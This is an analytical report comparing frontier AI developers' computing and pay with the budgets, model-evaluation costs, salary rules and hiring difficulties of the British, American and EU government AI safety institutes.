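For Google and Meta, Epoch AI counts chips instead of dollars. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and Meta's laboratory about 1.0 million, compared with 1.7 million at OpenAI. If a chip had cost them as much as it cost OpenAI, their computing in 2025 would have cost very roughly $15 billion for Google DeepMind and $10 billion for Meta. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips, and Google probably pays less per chip because it designs many of its own.

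### Capital spending

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build and equip at that price. But OpenAI owned very little of this. Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies made the investment, and OpenAI pays them rent. That rent is already in OpenAI's computing bill, so adding the $72 billion to the bill would count the same chips twice.

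Anthropic also rents most of its computing, although it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the construction. Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing. About half is due before December 2030, and the rest extends well into the 2030s. These commitments will become part of its annual costs as the capacity arrives.

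Google and Meta own their data centres and together hold about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns half of each company's share to its frontier laboratory. The rest serves cloud customers and older products such as recommendation systems. Their capital budgets therefore overstate what they spend on frontier models, by an amount only the companies know.

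| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $500m for the models of 2024 (estimate) | included in research computing | not published | not published |
| Research computing | $8bn to $11bn in 2025 (estimate) | at least $5.9bn in the first half of 2026, with internal use | not published | not published |
| Total computing | about $50bn in 2026 (planned) | $18.8bn from January to September 2026 | about $15bn in 2025 (very rough) | about $10bn in 2025 (very rough) |
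| Capital spending | mostly paid by cloud companies | $50bn announced in 2025, largely on credit | part of Google's | part of Meta's |

### The revenue ratio

People often express the gap as the time a developer takes to earn an institute's annual budget. A company with a run rate of $70 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) takes in about $8 million an hour, so it would earn AISI's £66 million in about eleven hours.

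That was roughly Anthropic's position at the end of September 2026. By 31 October its run rate had reached $81 billion, Khaleej Times reported. At that rate, AISI's budget equalled less than ten hours of Anthropic's revenue and CAISI's $10 million equalled 65 minutes, though neither budget had changed. The comparison also depends on the measure of revenue, since a run rate is not audited. Using Anthropic's reported revenue for the whole third quarter, $16.96 billion, AISI's budget equals between eleven and twelve hours. It equals a little over seven hours of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, which Epoch AI (2026) put at $105 billion in August.

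The ratio suggests that the industry as a whole is not short of money, since a thousandth of Anthropic's run rate would match the £60 million a year that the British government had planned for AISI before the October increase. It also gives an idea of which side wins when both want to hire the same engineer. But it is almost no guide to whether AISI can test a model properly, because most of a developer's money pays for training models and serving customers, and an evaluator does neither. If Anthropic's revenue doubled next month, testing its current model would cost the same as it does today.

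### The price of one evaluation

A better comparison starts with the price of the test. The cost of an evaluation has three main parts: use of the model, the human comparison and the evaluators' own time. For a closed-weight model, the usage cost is

tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. The number of tokens per attempt is the hardest of the four to predict. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step it normally reads the whole history of the attempt again. If every step adds *m* tokens and the attempt takes *k* steps, the model processes about

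*m* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens a step, an attempt of 200 steps comes to 40 million tokens, and one of 400 steps comes to 160 million. Doubling the length of the attempt quadruples the bill. Developers usually give a large discount on text that the model has already processed, and testers can have the agent summarise its older steps, which slows the growth. A summary can also lose a detail that the agent needs later, though, and then the test understates what the model can do.

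An evaluation with 20 tasks that would each take a professional about 16 hours costs about $80,000 if testers run each task 100 times, for 2,000 attempts at $40 each. The $40 figure assumes that an attempt takes 200 steps and that the average price after discounts is $1 per million tokens. Either assumption could be off by several times.

For the human comparison, three professionals attempt each task, which takes 960 hours in total and costs $144,000 at $150 an hour. In this example, that is more than the cost of testing the model. Some specialists would charge much more than $150, and a few, such as those with the right experience in virology, may not be available at any normal rate. An institute pays for the human comparison only once per set of tasks, but it pays for model testing with every release. The human results stay valid for the next model as long as the tasks remain secret and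 are still hard enough to be informative.

Staff time is the largest part of an evaluation's cost. If six people spend half a year building the tasks, running the tests, reading the records and writing the report, and each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the staff cost is $600,000.

| Part | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 20 tasks, 100 attempts, 40 million tokens, $1 per million | $80,000 |
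| Human comparison | 20 tasks, 16 hours, three people, $150 an hour | $144,000 |
| Staff | six people for half a year, $200,000 a year each | $600,000 |
| Total | | $824,000 |

At that price, AISI's £66 million would pay for more than a hundred evaluations a year, and CAISI's $10 million for twelve. Both could buy fewer in practice, because they also have to pay for managers, secure computers and research. AISI can still cover several kinds of risk for each important model and repeat a test that went wrong. CAISI has to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and Chinese models, and it would quickly use up twelve evaluations, because several developers release models every few months.

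The evaluator in this example spends a larger share of its money on people than a developer does. Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and research staff 29 to 49 percent. Staff make up 73 percent of the cost of the evaluation, or 90 percent with the outside professionals included. An institute can therefore work with a computing budget that would be far too small for a developer, but low pay affects most of what it does.

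Free usage from a developer would save only a tenth of the cost here, though it would also be cheap for the developer to provide. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs, so $80,000 of usage at the customer price might cost it $12,000. The real cost may be higher, because Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing capacity, and a paying customer could have used the same chips.

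Real testing can cost more than in the example. Epoch AI set a budget of $300 a problem for the 68 problems of its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, and spent more than $220,000 across all attempts. One pass at the full budget would cost $20,400, so the total equals about eleven passes, far fewer than the example's hundred attempts per task. A hundred such passes would cost just over $2 million, making model usage the largest item by a wide margin.

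### Rising costs and a flat budget

The usage bill may not stay small. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that running frontier models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The paper attributes the increase to larger models and longer reasoning before each answer.

If only the usage cost in the example grows at those rates, and the $744,000 for people stays the same, a flat budget of £60 million ($81 million) buys fewer evaluations each year:

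| Year | Cost at 3× a year | Evaluations for $81m | Cost at 18× a year | Evaluations for $81m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $0.8m | 98 | $0.8m | 98 |
| After one year | $1.0m | 82 | $2.2m | 37 |
| After two years | $1.5m | 55 | $27m | 3 |
| After three years | $2.9m | 27 | $470m | none |

At the low rate, growth barely affects the total in the first year because usage starts as a small part of it. By the third year, usage makes up about three quarters of the total. At the high rate, a single evaluation would cost more than AISI's entire budget within three years. With a flat budget of $10 million, CAISI could afford only three evaluations a year by then at the low rate, and none after two years at the high rate.

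An institute would probably respond by making each test smaller. If its usage bill stays constant while the price of an attempt triples every year, after two years it can afford only a ninth as many attempts, or 11 per task instead of 100. At a success rate of 30 percent, the margin of error on one task then grows from 9 percentage points to 27. The loss is worse for rare behaviour, because with 33 clean runs instead of 300, testers could rule out only rates above 9 percent instead of 1 percent. The institute would still publish the same number of reports, so readers might not notice how much weaker the evidence had become.

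The 18-fold rate is unlikely to last for several years, because ordinary customers also pay for these models and few could afford a bill that rises more than 300-fold in two years. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model, from September 2026, already costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. But that figure describes customers' work, and an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability will keep giving it harder tasks and more time.

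Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. An institute will therefore pay less every year to test whether a cheap model can now do what last year's best model did, but it will probably pay more to learn what the newest model can do at its best. It can save money by running short attempts on every task and long ones only on tasks where the model comes close to success. This works less well if a dangerous ability only appears after a very long attempt.

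Longer tasks also raise the human costs, which the table does not include. If models improve until only 40-hour tasks are still informative, the same comparison with 20 tasks and three people per task costs $360,000 instead of $144,000. It also takes longer to organise, because few professionals can give up a full working week at short notice. AISI's extra £120 million would help for a while, but if the cost of each attempt triples every year, in less than eight months even a doubled usage budget would pay for no more attempts than the institute could afford at the start.

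### Developers' own safety testing

The most relevant comparison would be between an institute's testing budget and what a developer spends on testing the same models for the same dangers, but the public accounts don't list that spending separately. Anthropic's three main costs are the cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. The leaked OpenAI accounts, as Jacobs describes them, use similar headings. Safety testing presumably falls mostly under research and development at both companies.

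At the pace of early 2026, 1 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal work would come to about $119 million a year, a third more than AISI's whole budget. There is no public evidence that Anthropic uses 1 percent of this computing for safety tests, and the actual share could be a tenth of that or several times more.

Even a published figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret, because the same work can serve both safety and sales. A developer that tests whether its model can find weaknesses in software learns about both the danger and a product it wants to sell. Work that stops a model from giving harmful answers also makes it more acceptable to business customers. One company might count all of this as safety spending while another counts only the final checks before release. The first would look far more careful even if both did the same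 work.

Some costs of caution would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a delay can cost a company far more in lost sales than a team of testers does. thezvi is more critical of the filing and thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors are the main audience for such a document, so Anthropic had a reason to sound as normal as possible, and its wording is weak evidence of what it spends on safety. A breakdown of that spending by staff time, computing and outside contracts, with the same definitions for every developer, would be much stronger evidence.

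## Government pay scales and developers' pay

An institute spends most of its evaluation money on people but cannot freely set their pay. AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all hire under government systems designed for ordinary civil servants, though some allow more exceptions than others. Developers can pay what they like and add company shares, which no government can offer.

### Britain's technical allowance

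Each British department divides its staff into grades and sets a salary range for each grade. AISI keeps the base salaries from this system and adds a technical allowance, which often comes close to doubling them. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advertisement lists five levels. The last column of the table applies AISI's employer pension rate, 28.97 percent, to the base salary:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
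|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The four base salaries appear to match the ordinary grades from Higher Executive Officer to Grade 6, the highest grade below the senior civil service. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, staff receive the second part, the "allowance", in the same paycheque and can spend it as they wish, not just on work expenses.

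Many British departments pay their programmers and data specialists under a common framework for digital, data and technology jobs. AISI's technical posts are outside that framework because they require deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI architectures. This exemption lets AISI offer a research engineer £95,000, about twice the base salary for the same level.

The allowance does not count towards the pension. AISI contributes £21,600 a year at Level 7, but would contribute £42,000 if the whole £145,000 counted. An engineer promoted from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gets £10,000 more in salary but no increase in pension contributions.

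AISI has not raised its salary bands for more than two years. In April 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised £105,000 to £135,000 at Levels 5 and 6, the same range it offers now. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, £135,000 in September 2026 was worth about £126,000 in April 2024 prices.

Base salaries rose over this period, but AISI reduced the allowance by the same amount. The Level 4 base was £42,495 in IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*, a copy of an AISI advertisement from November 2025. It had reached £44,195 by June 2026 and £47,355 by September, when AISI published its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement. The top Level 4 salary, including the allowance, stayed at £95,000. A new recruit at that salary therefore gets about £1,400 a year more in employer pension contributions than one hired in late 2025, but no higher salary. The advertisements cover only new offers,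 so AISI may treat existing staff differently.

British income tax also weakens the incentive to move up a level. Between £100,000 and £125,140, a range that includes all of Level 5, an employee loses £1 of tax-free allowance for every £2 earned, which raises the combined rate of income tax and National Insurance to 62 percent. An engineer who moves from the top of Level 4 to the top of Level 5 gets a £20,000 raise and keeps about £8,600 of it.

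#### Salaries above £145,000

According to the New York Times, AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000. This ceiling may be related to Treasury guidance from 2018, under which most new public salaries of £150,000 or more need the consent of the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister. A ceiling of £145,000 lets AISI hire its most senior engineers without a ministerial decision on each one.

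AISI has made exceptions for particular posts. When it advertised for a research director in 2025, it offered to consider paying more than the usual £105,000 to £145,000. In June 2026 it offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a chief research officer to lead the institute alongside its director. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement also includes an employer pension contribution of £66,631, 28.97 percent of the full £230,000. The chief research officer would earn about 1.6 times as much as a Level 7 engineer and get three times the pension contribution.

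The chief research officer's minimum salary is £85,000 above the highest standard level. AISI can pay well above its table when the government considers a post important enough, but so far it has advertised such salaries only for leaders. An excellent researcher who does not want to run an organisation would probably stay at £145,000.

### The American ceiling

Most American federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay table with fifteen grades. Since the late 1980s, NIST has used its own system, which groups those grades into five bands. Managers can set a starting salary anywhere within a band and base raises on performance, so CAISI has more freedom to set pay than many federal offices. An engineer with five years' experience and a strong record would probably enter Band IV, which covers grades 13 and 14. In Washington, that band pays roughly $122,000 to $187,000 in 2026.

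Federal law caps ordinary salaries, including the supplement for expensive cities, at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay table for senior political appointees. The cap is $197,200 in 2026. It matters more in San Francisco, where the local supplement is larger and the top of Band IV reaches the cap. A very senior scientist in Band V there can earn no more than a colleague at the top of Band IV.

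AISI's £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. AISI is known for generous pay because it pays far more than other British government bodies, but it had to set aside its normal rules to offer what an American agency can pay a senior scientist under standard rules. CAISI is therefore at a disadvantage to AISI mostly because of its smaller budget, and much less because of its pay scale.

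#### Exceptions available to CAISI

| Exception | Who approves it | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rates | Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | raises salaries for an occupation or place where agencies struggle to hire | $197,200 |
| Recruitment and retention bonuses | usually the agency | adds up to 25 percent of salary a year in most cases | $253,100 in total pay for the year |
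| Critical-position pay | OPM, with the White House budget office | raises the salary for one post that needs exceptional expertise | $253,100, or more with the president's written approval |
| Direct hiring | OPM | lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition | no effect on pay |

Special rates are subject to the same ceiling, so they would help CAISI with junior engineers but not with senior ones. Bonuses are more useful. Someone at the ceiling with a 25 percent bonus would get $246,500 in a year, just below the limit on total pay. But the agency has to justify a bonus, and the recipient usually has to commit to staying.

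Critical-position pay is the strongest exception, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. CAISI would have to compete for them with every other agency with hard-to-fill jobs. It might get a few for its lead scientists but could hardly staff a whole team this way.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, hopes that more money will help CAISI recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. The money would pay for more staff and more bonuses, but even with $100 million a year, CAISI could not pay an engineer more than $197,200 in ordinary salary.

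H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, does not appear to solve the problem either. FedScoop's account of it mentions no exemption from the pay rules, and an agency with its own law is still subject to the general pay ceilings unless Congress writes an exception. Congress has done this for other bodies, including several financial regulators, so the bill's sponsors would have precedent for adding one.

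### The European pay grid

The AI Office recruits many of its specialists as contract agents. The Commission assigns contract agents to one of four function groups according to the type of work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) puts paralegals in function group III and technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in group IV, the highest. In July 2026 the office invited applications for about 40 posts during 2027, subject to the budget.

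Within a group, education and years of experience determine the starting grade, and the grade determines the pay. An engineer who can test whether outsiders could steal a model's weights therefore starts on the same salary as an equally qualified operations specialist who prepares briefings and follows up on missed deadlines. This is fair in that it treats similar careers alike, but it prevents the AI Office from paying more for the skills that are hardest to find, whereas AISI does so through its allowance.

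Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recent AI Office advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. At the article's exchange rate, that is about €46,500 to €101,500 a year, or €3,900 to €8,500 a month. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, considers the salaries good by the standards of almost any other sector, but not competitive for AI experts.

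#### Tax and allowances

The AI Office's pay is better than the published salaries suggest, because EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax. Its rates rise from 8 to 45 percent, but the higher rates apply only to the upper slices of a large salary. For a contract agent in the lower half of the advertised range, the tax comes to well under a tenth of basic pay. Transformer calls the tax "minimal", which is fair for these posts but less so for a director.

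Staff who move to Belgium from another country usually also get a tax-free expatriation allowance of 16 percent, and those with families can get more. By a rough calculation, a Belgian company would have to offer a single engineer about twice the contract agent's basic salary to match the agent's take-home pay. Someone who already lives in Brussels would not normally get the allowance, so their advantage is smaller.

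These contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six years. An engineer who leaves a permanent job for one of these posts therefore takes a risk that is not reflected in the salary. The Commission can also hire some specialists as temporary agents on the better-paid grid for administrators. That could help with a few senior posts, but the grid still limits pay, and even its top salaries are far below what a developer can pay.

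### Developers' pay

A developer's offer usually has three parts: a salary, a bonus and shares in the company. The employee typically receives the shares in instalments over about four years and loses the remaining ones by leaving early. (People in the industry call this vesting.)

Public data on these offers is much better for salaries than for shares. California and New York require employers to include a pay range in most job advertisements, but the range covers only salary. American companies that sponsor a foreign worker's visa must also report the wage to the Labor Department, which publishes it, again without the shares. Comparing government salaries with these figures shows a gap but misses a large part of it. Britain has no such law for job advertisements, so outsiders know less about salaries in London. In Brussels and Paris, EU rules on pay transparency should give applicants more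 information, though companies can comply by telling candidates privately.

Transformer's article instead describes total packages, reporting that technical workers at top AI companies "can easily earn" seven figures and that a few get hundreds of millions of dollars. The New York Times found that many AISI employees had given up multimillion-dollar packages. This does not show what a typical engineer earns, because AISI looks for people whom developers also want, and reporters are more likely to write about those with the largest offers.

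The leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025 allow a rough check on pay. Excluding the payments to Microsoft, the company's research and development costs were about $8.6 billion, including salaries and shares. If a quarter of that went on pay for 4,000 people, the average was about $540,000 each, and if half did, it was almost $1.1 million. The headcount and the fractions are assumptions, but the result suggests that half a million to a million dollars is a realistic range for total compensation at a leading developer.

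An average can also be well above what most people get. If 999 researchers each earn $1 million and a company hires one more for $200 million, the average rises to about $1.2 million, although nobody else has had a raise. A company makes offers of that size, more than twice AISI's annual budget, to a handful of people whom it expects to change its fortunes. An institute that needs someone to build a mock network and read the records of test runs is competing with the company's ordinary offers instead.

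### One engineer, four employers

This example uses a single research engineer with five years' experience and no children, who could work for any of the four employers. In its June 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to fill one such post at Level 4, or at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. The example uses the top of the Level 4 pay range, £95,000 (about $128,000).

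At CAISI, the engineer gets $150,000, near the middle of Band IV in Washington. At the AI Office, the basic salary is $70,000, in the lower part of the advertised range, because that range also covers people with much longer careers. The engineer moves to Brussels from another EU country, so also gets the expatriation allowance.

The example includes two developer offers. The ordinary offer is worth $500,000 a year, with $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares. The strong offer is worth $1 million a year, with $350,000 in salary and $650,000 in shares. The totals come from the rough range for OpenAI and Transformer's mention of seven-figure pay, but the split between salary and shares is an assumption.

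| Employer | Salary and allowances | Shares | Employer pension contribution | Total compensation | Left after tax, without pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, London | $128,000 | none | $19,000 | $147,000 | $89,000 |
| CAISI, Washington | $150,000 | none | about $30,000 | $180,000 | $104,000 |
| AI Office, Brussels | $81,000 | none | about $17,000 | $98,000 | $75,000 |
| Developer, ordinary offer | $300,000 | $200,000 | not counted | $500,000 | $281,000 |
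| Developer, strong offer | $350,000 | $650,000 | not counted | $1,000,000 | $546,000 |

The last column deducts income tax and compulsory social contributions, but not employees' own pension contributions. The developer figure uses British tax and treats shares as income in the year the employee receives them. The engineer would keep a similar proportion of their pay in San Francisco. The figures for CAISI and the AI Office are rougher than the one for AISI because they use an assumed salary and approximate tax and pension rates.

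Tax narrows the gap with the developer somewhat, since the ordinary offer is almost four times AISI's salary before tax and just over three times after it. Tax makes more difference between the institutes. The AI Office's basic salary is 55 percent of AISI's, but after tax and with the expatriation allowance, its engineer takes home 84 percent as much as AISI's.

The same developer package would not be equally available in all three regions. Companies often pay less in Europe than in San Francisco, so CAISI staff are more likely than AISI staff to receive the strong offer. An AISI engineer could change employers without moving, because London has several large AI laboratories, but Brussels has no comparable cluster. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe's AI experts often go to America for higher pay or settle in cities such as London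 and Paris. For most engineers at the AI Office, earning a developer's salary would mean leaving Belgium and giving up the low EU tax.

#### What the pensions are worth

Pensions are the only part of the pay package where the institutes may do better than a developer, but many technical staff will not stay long enough to benefit, and few 30-year-olds will choose a job for its pension. The British scheme is generous, promising an inflation-protected yearly pension of 2.32 percent of pensionable pay for each year of work. On a Level 4 base of £47,355, a year at AISI adds about £1,100 to the yearly pension, which is paid from state pension age until death.

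Someone who leaves the British scheme within two years normally gets a refund or a transfer instead of a pension. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute offered terms of 12 to 24 months, so some of its recruits would barely have qualified. The American scheme requires five years of service, longer than many people would stay for one of Kratsios's tours of duty. The EU scheme generally requires ten years, but an AI Office contract agent can stay for at most six. Agents who leave can transfer the value of their contributions to another pension, but they do not get the EU pension unless they find another job in the institutions.

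All three governments set up these pensions for career public servants but also apply them to technical staff hired for a few years. Cash would be worth more to these employees. AISI already favours cash to some extent by paying a large allowance on which it makes no pension contribution.

### How much of the gap is shares

Shares account for roughly half to four fifths of the pay gap, depending on the offer and the institute. Under the ordinary offer, the developer pays $353,000 a year more than AISI, and $200,000 of that, or 57 percent, is in shares. Under the strong offer, shares make up 76 percent of the gap. The corresponding figures are 63 and 79 percent for CAISI, and 50 and 72 percent for the AI Office.

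Employees do not know what those shares will be worth when they can sell them. If their value changes after the company grants them, the total changes as follows:

| Value of the shares | Ordinary offer | Multiple of AISI's total | Strong offer | Multiple of AISI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | $300,000 | 2.0 | $350,000 | 2.4 |
| Half the value at grant | $400,000 | 2.7 | $675,000 | 4.6 |
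| Unchanged | $500,000 | 3.4 | $1,000,000 | 6.8 |
| Three times the value at grant | $900,000 | 6.1 | $2,300,000 | 15.6 |

Even if the shares became worthless, an engineer would earn about twice as much at the developer as at the institute. A fall in AI share prices would therefore narrow the pay gap, but would not close it unless developers also cut salaries. The salary alone in the developer's ordinary offer is close to the £230,000 that AISI offered for its chief research officer.

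Recent history makes the top of the range look more likely than it probably is. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by spring 2026. It then listed at $1.5 trillion, 375 times the 2023 value. Early shareholders did not gain quite that much per share, because the company issued many new shares to raise money.

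An engineer who joins Anthropic now gets shares at a price that already includes this growth. For those shares to triple in value, the company would have to be worth about $4.5 trillion, even if it issued no more shares. Recruits in late 2026 should therefore not expect the gains that recruits in early 2023 got, and institutes should not assume those gains when estimating the pay they compete against.

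How easily employees can sell their shares depends on the developer. Google DeepMind and Meta can offer shares in large listed companies, which staff can sell soon after they receive them, so these awards are close to a salary that moves with the stock market. Anthropic is now listed too, though employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell. OpenAI has not listed yet, so its staff can sell only in share sales that the company permits. Two offers of $500,000 can therefore differ a lot in practice, and a cautious engineer might reasonably count an unlisted share at half its stated value. At that discount, the developer's ordinary offer would exceed AISI's pay by $253,000 a year.

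## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

The pay gap has hurt the AI Office and CAISI more than AISI. The AI Office has struggled to fill senior posts and CAISI keeps losing directors, while AISI has built a technical team of about a hundred people on salaries far below what developers pay. AISI and CAISI have almost the same salary ceiling, so something other than pay must explain much of the difference between them.

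### How many people the institutes employ

AISI reported just over 30 technical researchers in a May 2024 progress report. By August 2025 it had about 90, among roughly 250 staff, according to Transformer. Its website now lists more than 100 technical staff, so growth has slowed. A New York Times article from spring 2026, which The Indian Express republished, gives "roughly 100 employees" for the whole institute. The newspaper probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total, since there is no sign that AISI lost 150 people.

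CAISI does not publish a headcount. In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If that refers to AISI's total of 250, CAISI has at most about 80 people, and if it refers to technical staff, CAISI has about 30. The lower end looks more likely because, at $200,000 a person including overheads, 75 people would use up CAISI's $15 million a year (with the loan) and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

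The AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. In July 2026 a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the total was 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office had grown by about 20 people and was still about 15 short of its target seven months after the deadline. This is the clearest sign of slow hiring at any of the three.

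| Institute | Date | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | May 2024 | not published | just over 30 |
| AISI | August 2025 | about 250 | about 90 |
| AISI | 2026 | not published | more than 100 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | at most about 80 (calculated) | not published |
| AI Office | autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not published (27 "technology specialists" recruited in 2024) |
| AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | not published (38 people in the safety unit, most of them technical) |

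### Counting the AI Office's safety unit

Estimates of how many of the AI Office's 145 people test models ranged from about 35 to more than 40 in 2026, mainly because they covered different groups on different dates.

The best figure for the unit's staff is 38, from the same Commission official, who also put the regulation and compliance team at 34. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had put the unit at 36. Before that, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A few departures would explain the difference, and so would counting trainees or experts on loan from national governments differently.

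The figure of about 35 is an outside estimate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, used it for the people who work on enforcement, which could mean the safety unit, the compliance team or some of each. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, also gives about 35 and credits a researcher named Touzet, but with a different first name, so this is probably the same estimate. The two teams have 72 people in total.

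AP reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares had reported the day before that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so AP's figure does not mean that 38 new people started work that summer. They are very likely the same posts as the roughly 40 for which the Office invited applications in July, and adding the two figures would then count them twice. The safety unit also happens to have 38 staff now, but it will probably not double even if the budget passes in full, because some of the new posts will go to lawyers and operations staff.

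Critics want a much larger team. An open letter asked for 160 people by 2030, and Dagens PS reported that work on the most capable models would probably need more than 150. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units combined. Those units had 72 people in July 2026.

### Obstacles other than pay

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that hiring at the AI Office takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Higher pay might persuade more of them to wait, but faster decisions would also help and would cost less.

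The Office's most senior technical posts stayed empty longest. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, complained that after more than 100 days the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. In autumn 2025 it still had neither, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. They mention what a suitable scientist could earn at a developer, but their main worry was that the Commission would choose an adviser from its own staff. Higher pay could not have attracted an outside scientist if the post was restricted to insiders. They also thought the vacancy would make other recruitment harder, because good researchers want to work for someone they respect.

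#### Nationality and location

The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. It also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described as an unwritten political wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that even if the Office had room for more people, the pool of European AI experts was very small, and few of them choose to live in Brussels.

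CAISI requires American citizenship, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. This excludes a large part of the American AI workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers study and work, found that only about 37 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but many have not. CAISI also expects staff to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office is close to the people CAISI wants to hire, but also to the companies that want to hire its staff.

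AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many of its technical posts. An American leads its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The AI Office could not have hired him unless he also had an EU passport.

#### Clearance and paperwork

Staff who handle classified material need a security clearance, which can add months to hiring after an agency has chosen someone. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for one in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CAISI hires far fewer people, and not all of them need a clearance, though those who work with the intelligence agencies presumably do. A NIST advertisement for a post on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team lists a suitability check, a drug test and a financial disclosure form, but no clearance.

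The same advertisement uses direct-hire authority, which NIST has because of a "severe shortage of candidates". This authority lets managers choose any qualified applicant without ranking all of them or giving preference to veterans. The job requirements still suit an ordinary government IT job better than research on frontier models. Applicants need IT experience that demonstrates four general skills, including customer service, and they cannot qualify through education. NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. A recent PhD graduate would have to fit several years of research into those pages and present it as work experience to a personnel office that may not know the field.

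Faster procedures and higher salaries do not help when there are no vacancies. In December 2025 CAISI was looking for a research scientist and gave applicants 25 days to apply, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. By 30 September 2026 its careers page listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no reason, but CAISI's funding was about to continue at the old level under the stopgap law, so lack of money is a more likely explanation than lack of applicants.

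#### Contract terms

Many of the jobs are temporary. The Frontier Assessment appointment can last up to four years without a new competition, but the recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". In most private jobs, an employee who does well can expect to stay without such a certification. The requirement matters most to an engineer who would give up unvested shares to join, because they would not get those shares back if the agency didn't keep them.

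The six-year limit on the AI Office's contract agents and the short terms of AISI's early recruits also cause people to leave, even those content with their pay.

#### How much is due to pay

AISI's higher salaries could explain why it grew faster than the AI Office, but so could other differences. AISI is in London, can recruit from more nationalities and, according to its chair, Ian Hogarth, has a structure that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Uuk added that many AISI staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models, without a regulator's duties.

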